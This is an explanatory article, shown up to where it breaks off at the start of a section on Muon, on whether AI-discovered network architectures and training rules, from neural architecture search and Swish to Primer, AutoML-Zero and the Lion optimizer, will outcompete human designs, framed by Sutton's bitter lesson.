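# Will AI-designed architectures and training methods outcompete the ones humans understand?

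## The bitter lesson and what it would mean to apply it to AI design

The bitter lesson is the claim that, over the history of artificial intelligence (AI), general methods that use large amounts of computation have in the long run beaten methods built on human knowledge. The name comes from *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards). The lesson is bitter for researchers because the expertise they spent years putting into their programs turned out to matter less than cheaper computers.

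People usually apply the lesson to what an AI system knows. It is much less clear whether the lesson also applies to how people build the system. *Reinforcement Learning for Neural Model Editing* (2026) notes that engineers still typically train neural networks with optimization formulas that people devised. People also designed the basic layout of most networks. But for about a decade researchers have also used programs to search for such designs automatically, and lately they have used AI agents to do it. If the lesson holds here, machine-found designs should eventually displace human ones, and there is no guarantee that anyone will be able to explain them.

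### Sutton's argument

The argument starts from the falling price of computation. Over the few years of a typical research project, the available computing power looks roughly constant, so the natural way to improve a program is to build in more knowledge of the problem. Over a somewhat longer period, computation becomes vastly cheaper. Methods that can use much more of it then overtake those that rely on built-in knowledge, which have often become too complicated to benefit from the extra computing power.

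Sutton draws his evidence from four fields. The chess program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive search through possible moves, which dismayed researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. Search succeeded in Go about twenty years later, in programs that also learned to judge positions by playing against themselves. In the 1970s, DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants drew on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract, but they lost to entrants using hidden Markov models, a statistical method that needed much more computation. Early computer vision programs looked for edges or other features that people had specified, while modern neural networks learn their features from images.

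By Sutton's account, built-in knowledge helped at first in each case, then progress levelled off, and the breakthrough came from search or learning at scale. He concludes that because the world is endlessly complex, researchers should stop building their own discoveries about it into their programs and build in "only the meta-methods" that can make such discoveries.

The evidence for the lesson depends partly on the choice of fields. The blog post *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025) points out that all four have goals that are easy to score. A chess game has a winner, and a transcript either matches the recording or doesn't. The post also describes a chess program, Leela, that is a nearly pure example of the lesson, since it started from only the rules and learned by playing at enormous scale. Stockfish overtook it with a learned network hundreds of times smaller, set inside a search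 program that people had written and refined by hand. This only partly counts against the lesson, because Stockfish needed the learned network to fix its weak, human-written judgement of positions. Sutton also claims less for the lesson than many of its admirers do. In the interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it is an observation about 70 years of history and need not hold for the next 70.

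### What a model learns and what people choose for it

A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights, which training sets from data. Sutton's examples, such as edge detectors and rules of thumb about chess positions, are things a network can now learn in its weights. But somebody has to choose the network's design before training can start.

The architecture is the arrangement of operations that the input passes through, including the layers, their order and their connections. Today's language models use an architecture called the transformer. The loss function is a formula that gives a single number for how wrong the network's output is. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next. The optimizer is the formula that turns the loss into changes to the weights. "Update rule" is the broadest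 term and covers the whole procedure by which experience changes the weights. In ordinary training, that procedure consists of the loss and the optimizer. In reinforcement learning, nobody supplies the right answers, so the update rule also has to specify how to learn from rewards.

The simplest optimizer is gradient descent. Write θ for the weights and g for the gradient, which lists, for every weight, how steeply the loss rises when that weight goes up a little. To lower the loss, move every weight a small step the other way:

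θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − α · gₜ

Here t is the step number and α, the learning rate, sets the step size. In practice each gradient comes from a small random batch of the data, which makes it noisy. Using one α for all weights is also a problem, because a step size that suits a weight with large gradients barely moves one with small gradients.

Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, dealt with both problems by keeping two running averages for every weight. One step of Adam goes as follows:

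1. mₜ = β₁ · mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁) · gₜ. This is a running average of the gradient, and it smooths out the noise.
2. vₜ = β₂ · vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂) · gₜ². This is a running average of the squared gradient, and it tracks how large the gradient usually is.
3. m̂ₜ = mₜ / (1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ₜ = vₜ / (1 − β₂ᵗ). Both averages start at zero and so come out too small early on; these divisions correct for that.
4. θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − α · m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε). This is the actual change to the weight.

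The suggested settings are α = 0.001, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸, where ε prevents division by zero. Because the fourth line divides the average gradient by its usual size, the gradient's scale cancels out. On the first step, a weight with a gradient of 0.02 and one with a gradient of 20 both move by about 0.001. Later, if a weight's gradient keeps changing sign, m̂ shrinks while v̂ does not, so the steps get shorter. More than ten years after Adam was published, *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025) still counts it among the most commonly used optimizers in deep learning.

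All of this is human knowledge, but about learning rather than about chess or speech. A week after Sutton's essay came out, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that human ingenuity had moved into the choice of network and training regime. His example was convolution, a type of layer that applies the same small filter across a whole image. People built it in so that a network could recognize an object wherever it appears. Sutton himself, discussing vision, names convolution as one of the few notions that modern networks still use.

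Sutton does not seem to see this as a problem. In a 2026 podcast, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he said that AI does need "fancy algorithms", but ones that scale with computation. On that reading, the lesson allows either people or AI to devise them. He does, however, want at least one part of the optimizer to be learned. To stop networks from forgetting old knowledge, he wants every weight to have its own step size, set by the learning process.

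### Clune's extension to the design itself

Two months after Sutton's essay, Jeff Clune, then at Uber AI Labs and the University of Wyoming, applied the lesson to the second level in *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019). He divides the history of computer vision into three stages. First people programmed the whole system, then they designed the features by hand and let a learning algorithm combine them, and from about 2012 they let the network learn everything. He expects the same to happen to "the machinery of machine learning itself". He lists dozens of components that people were then inventing one at a time, among them convolution, attention and Adam, and proposes to learn them all. An "AI-generating algorithm", or AI-GA, would do this from a simple start and eventually produce general AI.

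Clune's plan has three pillars: learning the architectures, learning the learning algorithms, and generating the environments in which the systems train. The first two cover the design choices described above, and both use nested loops. The inner loop trains a model with a candidate design, and the outer loop scores the trained model, changes the design and starts the inner loop again. Researchers call this meta-learning, or learning to learn.

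Clune has two main arguments for this approach besides the historical trend. The first is that it can use any amount of computation that becomes available, which is Sutton's criterion. The second is that it has worked before, since Darwinian evolution, an unintelligent outer loop, produced the human mind. The second argument shows only that such a search can succeed. Evolution used what Clune himself calls "unfathomable amounts of computation", and it is an open question how far anyone can reduce that amount.

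The main difference from chess and Go is the amount of compute each evaluation takes. A program can play out a game with little compute, but scoring a training method accurately requires a full training run. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that some meta-learning experiments take thousands of months of computing time on a TPU, Google's specialized AI chip. Researchers therefore score candidates on proxy tasks, which are smaller and need less compute than the target task, and hope that the ranking carries over.

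Clune also hedges his claims in other ways. He thought an AI-GA would still need some human-made building blocks, such as the types of artificial neuron to start from, and that hand-built systems would probably stay ahead in the near to middle term. He thought the automated path was more likely to reach general AI first, but he was highly uncertain. He expected that path to produce a machine "whose inner workings we do not understand".

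### Whose knowledge a general method uses

A newer objection concerns what counts as human knowledge. Anna Rogers, a researcher in natural language processing, separates two readings of the lesson. The hard reading is that scale is all you need, which she doubts many of her colleagues seriously believe. The soft reading is that approaches relying on human knowledge have historically lost to approaches relying on computation. In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, Rogers (2026) denies that large language models confirm the soft reading, though they appear to.

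Sutton was writing about the knowledge of the researchers who build a system. Language models contain little of that, but they train on a vast body of text that contains other people's knowledge. A Go program can generate as many games as needed, and each provides equally reliable information. Language has no comparable source of data, because people have to write the text, and synthetic text comes from models that learned from human writing. Rogers argues that scaling up has therefore made AI more dependent on human knowledge while giving researchers less control over it. Sutton partly agrees. He told Sequoia Capital that language models are both a positive and a negative example of the lesson, because they allowed enormous scaling but then the finite amount of text on the internet began to hold them back.

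The same objection applies to AI design. People usually choose the search space, meaning the set of designs that a search can propose, and write the evaluator, the program that scores the candidates. They often supply the starting point too, which can matter a great deal. Goldie and colleagues compared ways of finding reinforcement learning algorithms and found that a language model could propose good ones after only a few trials, provided it started from a good existing algorithm. The language model had also already learned from human text. The success of a machine-found design may therefore be due to computation or to the human knowledge built into the process, and we can tell which only from the details of the case.

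AI design, however, is closer to Go than to language in one respect. A training run produces a loss without anyone having to label anything. That makes optimizers and architectures fairly promising places to apply the bitter lesson, as long as scores from runs that use little compute predict scores from runs that use a lot.

AI agents that do research would further blur the lesson's line between handcrafted expertise and computation, because their expertise would itself be a product of computation. Patel asked Sutton whether it might make sense to have AI researchers handcraft solutions once there are millions of them and their number grows with the supply of computation. Sutton did not accept the premise. He answered that AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, improved on its predecessor AlphaGo by dropping human knowledge and learning from experience alone, and he asked why one would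 bring in another agent's expertise.

### Three meanings of "outcompete"

The claim that machine-found designs will outcompete human ones can mean three things, and a design may satisfy one but not another.

The most modest claim is that the design beats a tuned baseline, meaning a human-designed rival whose settings received a comparable search effort. Optimizers are very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, so a careless comparison can make almost anything look good. Kingma and Ba searched a dense grid of settings for the optimizers they compared and reported the best result for each. *CliffSearch* (2026), a system in which AI agents evolve algorithms, instead kept the training settings fixed for all candidates in its optimizer experiments. The best optimizer discovered with one set of prompts reached a loss of 1.7659, against 2.4420 for Adam, but no optimizer discovered with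 another set beat Adam. Since nobody tuned Adam for the test, we can't tell how much of the first margin came from the new formula and how much from settings that suited Adam badly.

"Outcompete" can also mean winning at large scale. A design that wins on a small proxy may lose its lead on a model a thousand times larger. The survey *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) treats this as the central methodological question about discovered optimizers. Whether they transfer depends on how closely the search tasks matched the scale, gradient behaviour and hardware limits of the real training run, so they need testing across a range of model sizes.

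The third meaning is that the builders of leading models adopt the design. This test is demanding, because a failed training run at that size is very expensive and engineers have good reason to stay with what they trust. It is also noisy, because habit or poor software support can keep a better method out for years, and companies often do not disclose how they train their best models.

### Forms of design, and the difference between reading and understanding

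A search can produce three kinds of result. The first is a formula or a piece of code, such as an optimizer a few lines long. The second is an architecture that connects familiar blocks in a new way. The third is a set of trained weights for a small neural network that serves as the training rule, taking in information about the training and outputting the changes to make. DiscoRL, a machine-found rule for reinforcement learning, is of the third kind.

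The people who set up a search largely decide what form its results will take, and they face a trade-off. According to *OPTScientist* (2026), which describes a system that searches for optimizers, unrestricted code search is flexible but tends to produce invalid programs that are hard to audit, while a narrow search space is easy to check but yields only local variants of known mechanisms. Neural networks escape some of these limits but are harder to interpret. OPEN, a learned optimizer that Goldie and colleagues studied, uses a dozen inputs for every weight, including six running averages of the gradient, the stage of training and a measure of whether the neuron downstream has gone dormant. Symbolic distillation tries to replace such a network with a short formula that behaves nearly the same. In Goldie and colleagues' tests, it scaled poorly to rules that have many inputs or a memory of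 earlier steps, which are the rules people would most like to have written down as formulas.

A short formula can be easy to read and still be poorly understood. A design is human-readable if an expert can follow it line by line, and human-understood if experts can also say why it works and predict when it will fail. Adam is readable, as the four lines above show. Kingma and Ba also offered a proof that on convex problems, where the loss surface is bowl-shaped, the average gap between Adam's loss and that of the best fixed weights shrinks to zero as training goes on. In *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (2018), Reddi, Kale and Kumar found an error in the proof and gave simple convex problems on which the gap does not shrink to zero. Even a correct proof would not have covered neural networks, whose loss surfaces are not convex. Kingma and Ba acknowledged this and relied on experiments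 instead.

So Adam, one of the field's standard optimizers, came into use without a theory for its main purpose. The same is true of SwiGLU, now a common component of language models. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) offered no explanation for its success, and *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) still described the reasons as unclear before proposing a partial explanation. Human authorship therefore guarantees at most that experts can read a method, not that they know why it works. A machine-found formula starts out about as well understood as Adam did, but a rule stored in trained weights starts out less understood because it has no lines for an expert to follow.

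## Neural architecture search, 2016 to 2021

Neural architecture search uses a program to choose a network's architecture. Researchers had evolved small networks this way for decades, but the field grew quickly after 2016, when a team at Google trained thousands of candidate networks in a single search. This was the first large test of whether computation could replace human judgement in designing AI systems, years before language model agents could run such searches.

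### The controller and its reward

Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, started from the observation that a list of choices can describe a network. For an image network, the list gives the height, width and number of the filters in each convolutional layer and the earlier layers that feed into it. They trained a second network, the controller, to write such lists. The search repeats four steps:

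1. The controller picks an architecture one choice at a time, drawing each choice from probabilities that depend on the previous ones.
2. The search program builds that network and trains it from scratch, in 50 passes through the training images.
3. It measures the network's accuracy on 5,000 images kept out of training. The best accuracy from the last five passes, cubed, is the reward R.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the controller's weights to make well-rewarded choices more likely.

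Ordinary gradient descent can't handle the fourth step, because accuracy has no gradient with respect to choices such as the number of filters. Zoph and Le used a rule that needs only the reward:

change in the controller's weights ∝ (R − b) · Σₜ ∇ log P(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

Here aₜ is the t-th choice, P is the probability the controller gave it, and ∇ marks the direction to change the controller's weights to raise that probability. The baseline b is a running average of earlier rewards. When a network beats the average, R − b is positive and all its choices become more likely, including any bad ones. The useful choices stand out only over many networks, which is one reason the search needs so much computation.

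In the image experiment, 800 GPUs trained 800 networks at a time, and the controller tried 12,800 architectures. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) says that the experiment took two weeks and that its result attracted substantial media attention.

The task was to classify images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes. The best network the search produced directly had an error rate of 4.47%. Zoph and Le then added 40 filters to every layer, which cut the error to 3.65%. DenseNet, a human design, had reached 3.74%, and an improved version of it 3.46%. So the search roughly matched the best human work without beating it. It also relied on human inventions for every part in its search space, including convolutions and skip connections (links that bypass layers).

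The result on text was stronger. On Penn Treebank, a small benchmark for predicting the next word, the controller designed a recurrent cell, the unit that older language models used to carry information from one word to the next. A model built with this cell reached a perplexity of 62.4, against 66.0 for the best earlier model. (Perplexity is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between, so lower is better.) This clear win over human designs was short-lived. In 2017 researchers published the transformer, which has no recurrent cells. Zoph and Le's search could not have found it, because the search space for text contained only recurrent cells.

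### Random designs as a baseline

Later search methods needed much less computation. *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017) describes a search on CIFAR-10 for small blocks of layers, or cells, which people can stack into larger networks. Other methods, such as ENAS and DARTS, let all the candidates share one set of weights, so a whole search took about as much computation as training a single network.

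It was less clear how much the searching itself contributed. Zoph and Le had found that their controller produced better networks than random search. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, tested a stronger version of random search, which trains many random designs briefly, drops the weak ones and uses the remaining computation to train the rest. It performed about as well as ENAS, with an error of 2.85% against a published 2.89% on CIFAR-10 and a perplexity of 56.4 against 56.3 on Penn Treebank. DARTS still did better than this baseline. But when Li and Talwalkar let random search share weights too, it performed about as well as DARTS on CIFAR-10 and set a new best result for searched designs on Penn Treebank. They also checked 12 recent conference papers that introduced search methods and found that none supplied everything needed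 to reproduce its results exactly.

In *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019) compared eight search methods with random sampling. For each method, they drew eight random designs from its search space and trained them in the same way as the designs the method had chosen. Across five image datasets, the chosen designs did worse than the random ones in 13 of 40 comparisons. The largest relative gain in accuracy was 2.87%. Yang and colleagues included only methods that could finish a search in under four GPU-days, so their results provide little evidence about searches as large as Zoph and Le's.

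Their follow-up experiments suggest why random designs did so well. They trained 214 random networks from the search space that DARTS uses, and every one scored between 96.18% and 97.56% on CIFAR-10. People had built the space so carefully that it contained hardly any bad designs. Training tricks such as blanking out patches of the images and training for longer added over 3 percentage points to accuracy, while the best gain from searching on this dataset was 0.69 points.

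With differences that small, which design ranks first is partly luck. When Yang and colleagues retrained 32 designs with different random numbers, the correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.48, where 1 would mean an identical order. When they changed the networks' depth, the correlation was 0.54, and some designs moved by as many as 18 places. This is a serious problem for proxy tasks, because many search methods choose a design in a shallow network and then use it in a deeper one.

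So a good part of the success that had seemed to come from computation came from human knowledge built into the search space and the training recipe.

### Simple rules that rivalled searched networks

A search of this kind returns one network but reveals little about why it is good. In *Designing Network Design Spaces* (2020), Radosavovic, Kosaraju and colleagues used their computation to find general rules instead. They began with a space of about 10¹⁸ image networks, each described by 16 settings, and briefly trained 500 random ones. They then looked for features the good networks shared, such as getting wider towards the output, restricted the space to networks with those features, and sampled again to check that the restriction had not made the results worse.

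After several rounds they found that a straight line describes this widening well:

uⱼ = w₀ + wₐ · j

Here uⱼ is the width of block j (a block is a group of a few layers), w₀ is the starting width and wₐ is the slope. Radosavovic and colleagues round each uⱼ, on a logarithmic scale, to one of the values w₀, w₀·wₘ, w₀·wₘ² and so on, so that neighbouring blocks can share a width. With w₀ = wₐ = 48 and wₘ = 2, the first six blocks have widths of 48, 96, 192, 192, 192 and 384. Six numbers describe the whole network: w₀, wₐ, wₘ, the depth and two settings for the inside of the blocks. They named this family of networks RegNet.

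"Designing Network Design Spaces" compared RegNet on ImageNet, a much larger image benchmark, with EfficientNet, a leading family that came from architecture search plus a rule for scaling up the result. Both families got the same basic training. Among the smallest networks, EfficientNet had the lower error, 24.9% against 25.9%. Among the largest, RegNet had the lower error, 20.1% against 21.5%, and it processed a batch of images in 113 milliseconds instead of 504. The training recipe again mattered more than the architecture, since the same large EfficientNet had originally reached an error of 16.7% after longer and more elaborate training.

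RegNet's design rules came from training hundreds of networks per round. Some of them contradicted normal practice. For instance, the best depth was about 20 blocks at every size, whereas people usually made bigger networks deeper. A person can write down and reuse these rules, but they describe good networks without explaining what makes them good.

### Searches for a better transformer

*Neural Architecture Search on Efficient Transformers and Beyond* (2022) describes the Evolved Transformer (2019) as the pioneering use of architecture search on transformers. Its evolutionary search started with copies of the human-designed transformer, then made altered copies of the good designs and dropped the rest. *Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* (2021) puts the cost of that search at up to $150,000, on 200 of Google's TPU chips. It also presents a method that cost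 about $1,250 per search and did slightly better in three of four runs.

Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) independently tested the Evolved Transformer in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* They rebuilt it and dozens of other proposed changes in one codebase, using the same settings and models of about 220 million weights. The Evolved Transformer ended with a higher loss than a lightly updated original Transformer (1.863 against 1.838). After further training on specific tasks, it scored higher on language understanding (73.67 against 71.66) but far lower on summarization (10.76 against 17.78). It also trained about 12% slower, despite needing fewer operations.

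Most of the other changes also failed to help, and people had designed most of those. The changes that did help were mainly ones that were minor, such as a different activation function, ones that made the model bigger or slower, or ones that came from the codebase the team was using. Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 methods to check the code, and all six who replied confirmed it. The fixed settings may have handicapped some designs, but when the team tried 25 configurations of one, the Universal Transformer, it still fell short of the original Transformer.

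In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 19 other modifications and models of 1.2 billion weights. Only two gains remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests, and at 3 billion weights one of those two designs broke down in training on all three attempts. Poor transfer therefore seems to be a problem for architecture research in general, whether a person or a machine produces the design.

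Primer, a model found by evolutionary search (So et al., 2021), did better than the Evolved Transformer. Its search had much more freedom, because it combined elementary operations such as addition, logarithms and matrix multiplication instead of ready-made layers. Most combinations of these operations are useless: 78% of random programs as long as the transformer could not train for more than five minutes. The search therefore started from the transformer, as the Evolved Transformer's had, and tried about 25,000 programs. Every candidate had the same training budget, so a slower design could win if it learned enough from each step to make up for the lost time.

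At 537 million weights, Primer matched the quality of T5, an established Google transformer, with 4.2 times less computation. T5 was a fairly weak baseline by then, and the saving was a factor of two against a transformer strengthened with the best human modifications. A version of Primer with 1.9 billion weights, more than 50 times the size of the models in the search, needed a third of the computation of a standard transformer. This is the best evidence from the period that a machine-found architecture could keep its advantage at larger scale, although that comparison did not include the strengthened transformer. In encoder-decoder models, which process the whole input before they produce any output, Primer only matched the strengthened transformer.

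### The parts that lasted

Neither design replaced the standard transformer. The lasting results of these years' searches were smaller, and the clearest examples are two activation functions. An activation function is a simple formula that a network applies to each number passing through a layer. Without one, a stack of layers could compute no more than a single layer can. The usual choice was ReLU, max(x, 0), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.

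Ramachandran, Zoph and Le (2017), in *Searching for Activation Functions*, set up a search that combined simple functions such as sines, square roots and maximums, and scored each combination in a small network on CIFAR-10. Complicated formulas consistently did worse than simple ones. The best was Swish:

f(x) = x · σ(βx), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The number β is either fixed or learned. Swish is close to ReLU for large positive and negative inputs but dips smoothly for inputs just below zero. It transferred well from the small proxy, raising ImageNet accuracy by 0.9 and 0.6 percentage points in two larger networks.

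The overview *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) calls Swish the first activation function found by automated search. People had already designed nearly the same function. Elfwing and colleagues had proposed the β = 1 version for reinforcement learning, as Ramachandran and colleagues acknowledge, and GELU, a human design from 2016, has a similar shape.

Swish reached language models through SwiGLU, which Shazeer introduced in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*. In an ordinary transformer, the feed-forward layer multiplies its input by a matrix, applies the activation function and multiplies by a second matrix. SwiGLU adds a third matrix, V, whose output acts as a gate:

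output = (Swish(xW) ⊗ xV) W₂

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying two lists number by number. Shazeer made the layer a third narrower to keep the total number of weights the same. The table gives the final loss (lower is better) for several versions of the layer, in Shazeer's tests and in later tests by Narang and colleagues, which used a different set-up.

| Feed-forward layer | *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* | Narang and colleagues |
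|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no gate | 1.677 | 1.838 |
| Swish, no gate | 1.683 | 1.847 |
| Gate, no activation function | 1.648 | 1.798 |
| Gate with Swish (SwiGLU) | 1.636 | 1.789 |
| Gate with GELU (GEGLU) | 1.633 | 1.792 |

Swish on its own was slightly worse than ReLU here. A gate without an activation function gave 70 to 80% of SwiGLU's improvement, and the human-designed GELU worked about as well as Swish inside the gate. Swish, the machine-found part of SwiGLU, therefore adds little beyond what human-designed components provide.

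Shazeer jokingly attributed the success of these layers to "divine benevolence". Lyu and colleagues later gave a partial explanation, which also concerns the gate. It is based on the condition number κ, which measures how unevenly training progresses in different directions. In their analysis, the loss after t steps is at most (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ times the starting loss, so a smaller κ guarantees a faster fall in the loss. With n training examples and d numbers per input, the gate lowers κ from the order of n/d to the order of n/d². The proof covers only two-layer networks with ReLU and random inputs, which are far simpler than language models, and it doesn't explain why Swish would help. SwiGLU still passes the test of adoption, since Lyu and colleagues describe it as the default in modern language models.

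The other survivor is squared ReLU, max(x, 0)², which was the most effective change in Primer. So and colleagues point out that a gated ReLU layer becomes squared ReLU if its two input matrices are identical, so the search may have found a way to get the benefit of a gate with less computation. Zhao and colleagues tested squared ReLU against a SwiGLU baseline. At 1.2 billion weights, it averaged 48.8% on 12 language tasks, against 48.3% for SwiGLU, but the difference was not statistically significant after their correction. At 3 billion, it led by 50.8% to 49.9%, with a single run of each. Five years after the search, squared ReLU is a credible rival to SwiGLU, though not a proven improvement.

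Primer also shows why such parts outlast the architectures they came from. Most of its gains came from two changes, squared ReLU and a small convolution inside the attention layers, and So and colleagues suggested that practitioners start with a version containing only those two. Much of the rest was an artifact of the proxy task. Very wide feed-forward layers helped a lot at 35 million weights but less in larger models. One gate worked only on text sequences of a fixed length, like those in the search. The program also multiplied some values by −1.12, which had no effect. The team could find and remove these parts because the search had produced a readable program that they could test piece by piece.

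## Lion, an optimizer found by evolutionary search

The architecture searches of 2016 to 2021 varied the network but used training rules designed by people. Lion, an optimizer that Google researchers published in 2023, came from a search over training rules. Less than two years later, people designed a strong rival, Muon, so the evidence comparing machine-found and human-designed optimizers is unusually good.

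### Learning algorithms from empty programs

Lion's search method grew out of *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020), a more ambitious attempt to evolve complete learning algorithms from 65 basic operations. These were roughly the operations taught by the end of high school, and the team left out derivatives and every machine learning concept. Each candidate program started empty and had one part that set up its memory, one that made predictions and one that learned from the right answers.

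Good programs are extremely rare in such a space. Even on the easiest task, linear regression, only about one random program in 10 million beat the standard method. Evolution found such programs five times as efficiently as random search, and its advantage grew on harder tasks. In architecture search, random search had done nearly as well as evolution. Real and colleagues then ran the evolutionary search on data generated by small neural networks, allowing only the operations such a network needs. Evolution produced a two-layer network with backpropagation, the standard procedure for calculating gradients.

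With a wider choice of operations, 10,000 parallel processes evolved programs that could distinguish two classes of CIFAR-10 images. The best one scored 84.06% on test images. A human-designed two-layer network, tuned with as much computation as the search used, scored 82.22%. The comparison was fair, but the baseline was weak, since the search space could not express convolution, which the best image networks relied on.

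Reading the evolved code took a lot of work. Real and colleagues stripped out redundant instructions, looked for snippets that recurred in separate runs, and then deleted those snippets or transplanted them into simpler programs to see what they did. When the task had ten classes instead of two, 24 of 30 runs calculated the learning rate from the average of the weights, compared with none of the 30 control runs. The team could read this rule but did not know why it helped.

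### The search that produced Lion

Three of the four AutoML-Zero researchers also worked on Lion. Chen, Liang and colleagues narrowed the problem to the optimizer in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023). Each candidate was a short program that received a weight, its gradient and the learning rate, and returned the change to the weight. It could use 45 mathematical functions and store two numbers per weight between steps.

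The search did not start from empty programs. Chen and colleagues had tried 2 million random programs on a small task, and the best was still much worse than AdamW, the usual version of Adam for language models, which also shrinks every weight slightly at each step. They therefore filled the starting population with 1,000 copies of AdamW. The search then repeated this cycle:

1. Draw two programs at random and take the better one as the parent.
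2. Copy it and mutate the copy by inserting a statement, deleting one, or changing one input or constant.
3. Check the copy without running it. If it contains an error, mutate the parent again. If it does the same calculation as an earlier program, reuse that program's score.
4. Otherwise, train a tiny network with it and record the result. Add the new program to the population and remove the oldest.

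The third step cut the computation about tenfold, because by the end of a run about 89% of new programs duplicated old ones. The proxy tasks used networks of two or three layers and took at most 20 minutes on one TPU chip. Each run used 100 chips for about three days, and the whole search took about 3,000 chip-days. As a check, Chen and colleagues used four times as much computation as a run to tune only AdamW's constants. The search's programs still beat the tuned AdamW, so their gains on the proxy tasks did not come from better settings alone.

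Some target tasks were more than 10,000 times larger than the proxies. Chen and colleagues found that programs could keep improving on a proxy while getting worse on a task 500 times larger. This began about 15% of the way through one run and 90% of the way through another, and runs where it began later tended to yield programs that transferred better. To find programs that transfer, the team tested them on a task 10 times larger than the proxy, then tested those that beat the baseline on a task 100 times larger.

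The winning program had 21 statements. Removing those that had no effect on the output left 12, and people reduced these to six. They found that two of the functions, an arcsine and a limit on the gradient's size, made no difference to quality. They also noticed that three statements together calculated m / √(m²), which is simply the sign of m: +1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one. Finally, they merged two running averages into one. With the constants rounded to 0.9 and 1.1, the average v that the program carried forward became

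−0.1g + 1.1 · (0.1g + 0.9v) = 0.01g + 0.99v

which is an ordinary running average with a factor of 0.99. (The unrounded constants would give about 0.998, so Lion's memory is shorter than that of the program the search found.)

### One step of AdamW and Lion

The table uses the same symbols as the description of Adam in the first section, plus λ for the weight decay, which sets how strongly each step shrinks the weight.

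| | AdamW | Lion |
|---|---|---|
| Blend of old and new gradients | mₜ = β₁mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)gₜ | cₜ = β₁mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)gₜ |
| Usual size of the gradient | vₜ = β₂vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)gₜ² | not used |
| New weight | θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − α(m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε) + λθₜ₋₁) | θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − α(sign(cₜ) + λθₜ₋₁) |
| Kept for the next step | mₜ and vₜ | mₜ = β₂mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)gₜ |

Lion's defaults are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.99. Its steps are larger than AdamW's, so it needs a smaller learning rate, and a larger weight decay coefficient λ to keep the effective weight decay (the learning rate times λ) similar.

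For example, a weight late in training might be 0.5, with m = 0.02, v = 0.0025 and a new gradient of −0.1. Suitable settings might be α = 0.001 and λ = 0.1 for AdamW, and α = 0.0001 and λ = 1 for Lion. Both optimizers first blend m with the new gradient to get 0.9 · 0.02 + 0.1 · (−0.1) = 0.008. AdamW divides this by the gradient's usual size, about 0.05, to get 0.16, then multiplies by α and lowers the weight by 0.00016. Lion keeps only the plus sign, so it lowers the weight by α, which is 0.0001. Weight decay subtracts another 0.00005 in both cases, leaving 0.49979 for AdamW and 0.49985 for Lion.

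Now suppose the new gradient had been −0.2. The blend would be −0.002, close enough to zero to suggest that the evidence is nearly balanced. AdamW would move the weight up by only 0.00004, but Lion would move it up by the full 0.0001. Lion always moves every weight by the same amount, however weak the evidence. This makes it sensitive to noise, which may be why it benefits from large batches. For one image model, the best batch size was 4,096 images with Lion and 256 with AdamW. Lion's advantage is that it stores one number per weight, while AdamW stores two.

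Optimizers have used the sign of the gradient since at least 1993. Lion was new in using two different averages, one to choose the direction and one to carry forward. When Chen and colleagues replaced them with a single average, a small image model's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 78.2%, below the 78.9% it reached with AdamW. Another evolutionary search, in *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025), also produced an optimizer with sign-based updates, though it kept Adam's scaling as well.

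### The original results

Chen and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay of Lion and the optimizers they compared it with. Lion's advantage was clearest on images. It raised the ImageNet accuracy of a mid-sized vision transformer from 75.5% to 77.4%, although the gain shrank to 0.65 percentage points when training used heavily altered images. In one pretraining experiment, Lion matched AdamW's accuracy with a fifth of the computation, and an image generator needed 2.3 times fewer training steps with Lion.

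The results on language were weaker. On small datasets, Lion trained models up to twice as fast as AdamW. But when the team trained models of 1.1 to 7.5 billion weights on 300 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one), Lion's perplexity was no better than that of Adafactor, an optimizer similar to Adam that uses less memory. Lion's scores on language tasks were slightly higher. At the largest size, it averaged 24.7 on text generation, against 24.1 for Adafactor. But Chen and colleagues considered perplexity the more reliable measure. Google did adopt Lion for a model that predicts clicks on search ads.

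### Muon, a human-designed rival

*Muon* (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, late 2024) introduced an optimizer that makes use of how weights are grouped. Most of a network's weights belong to matrices, which turn a layer's inputs into its outputs. Adam and Lion treat each weight separately, but Muon keeps a running average, M, of the gradient for a whole matrix and changes M as a unit.

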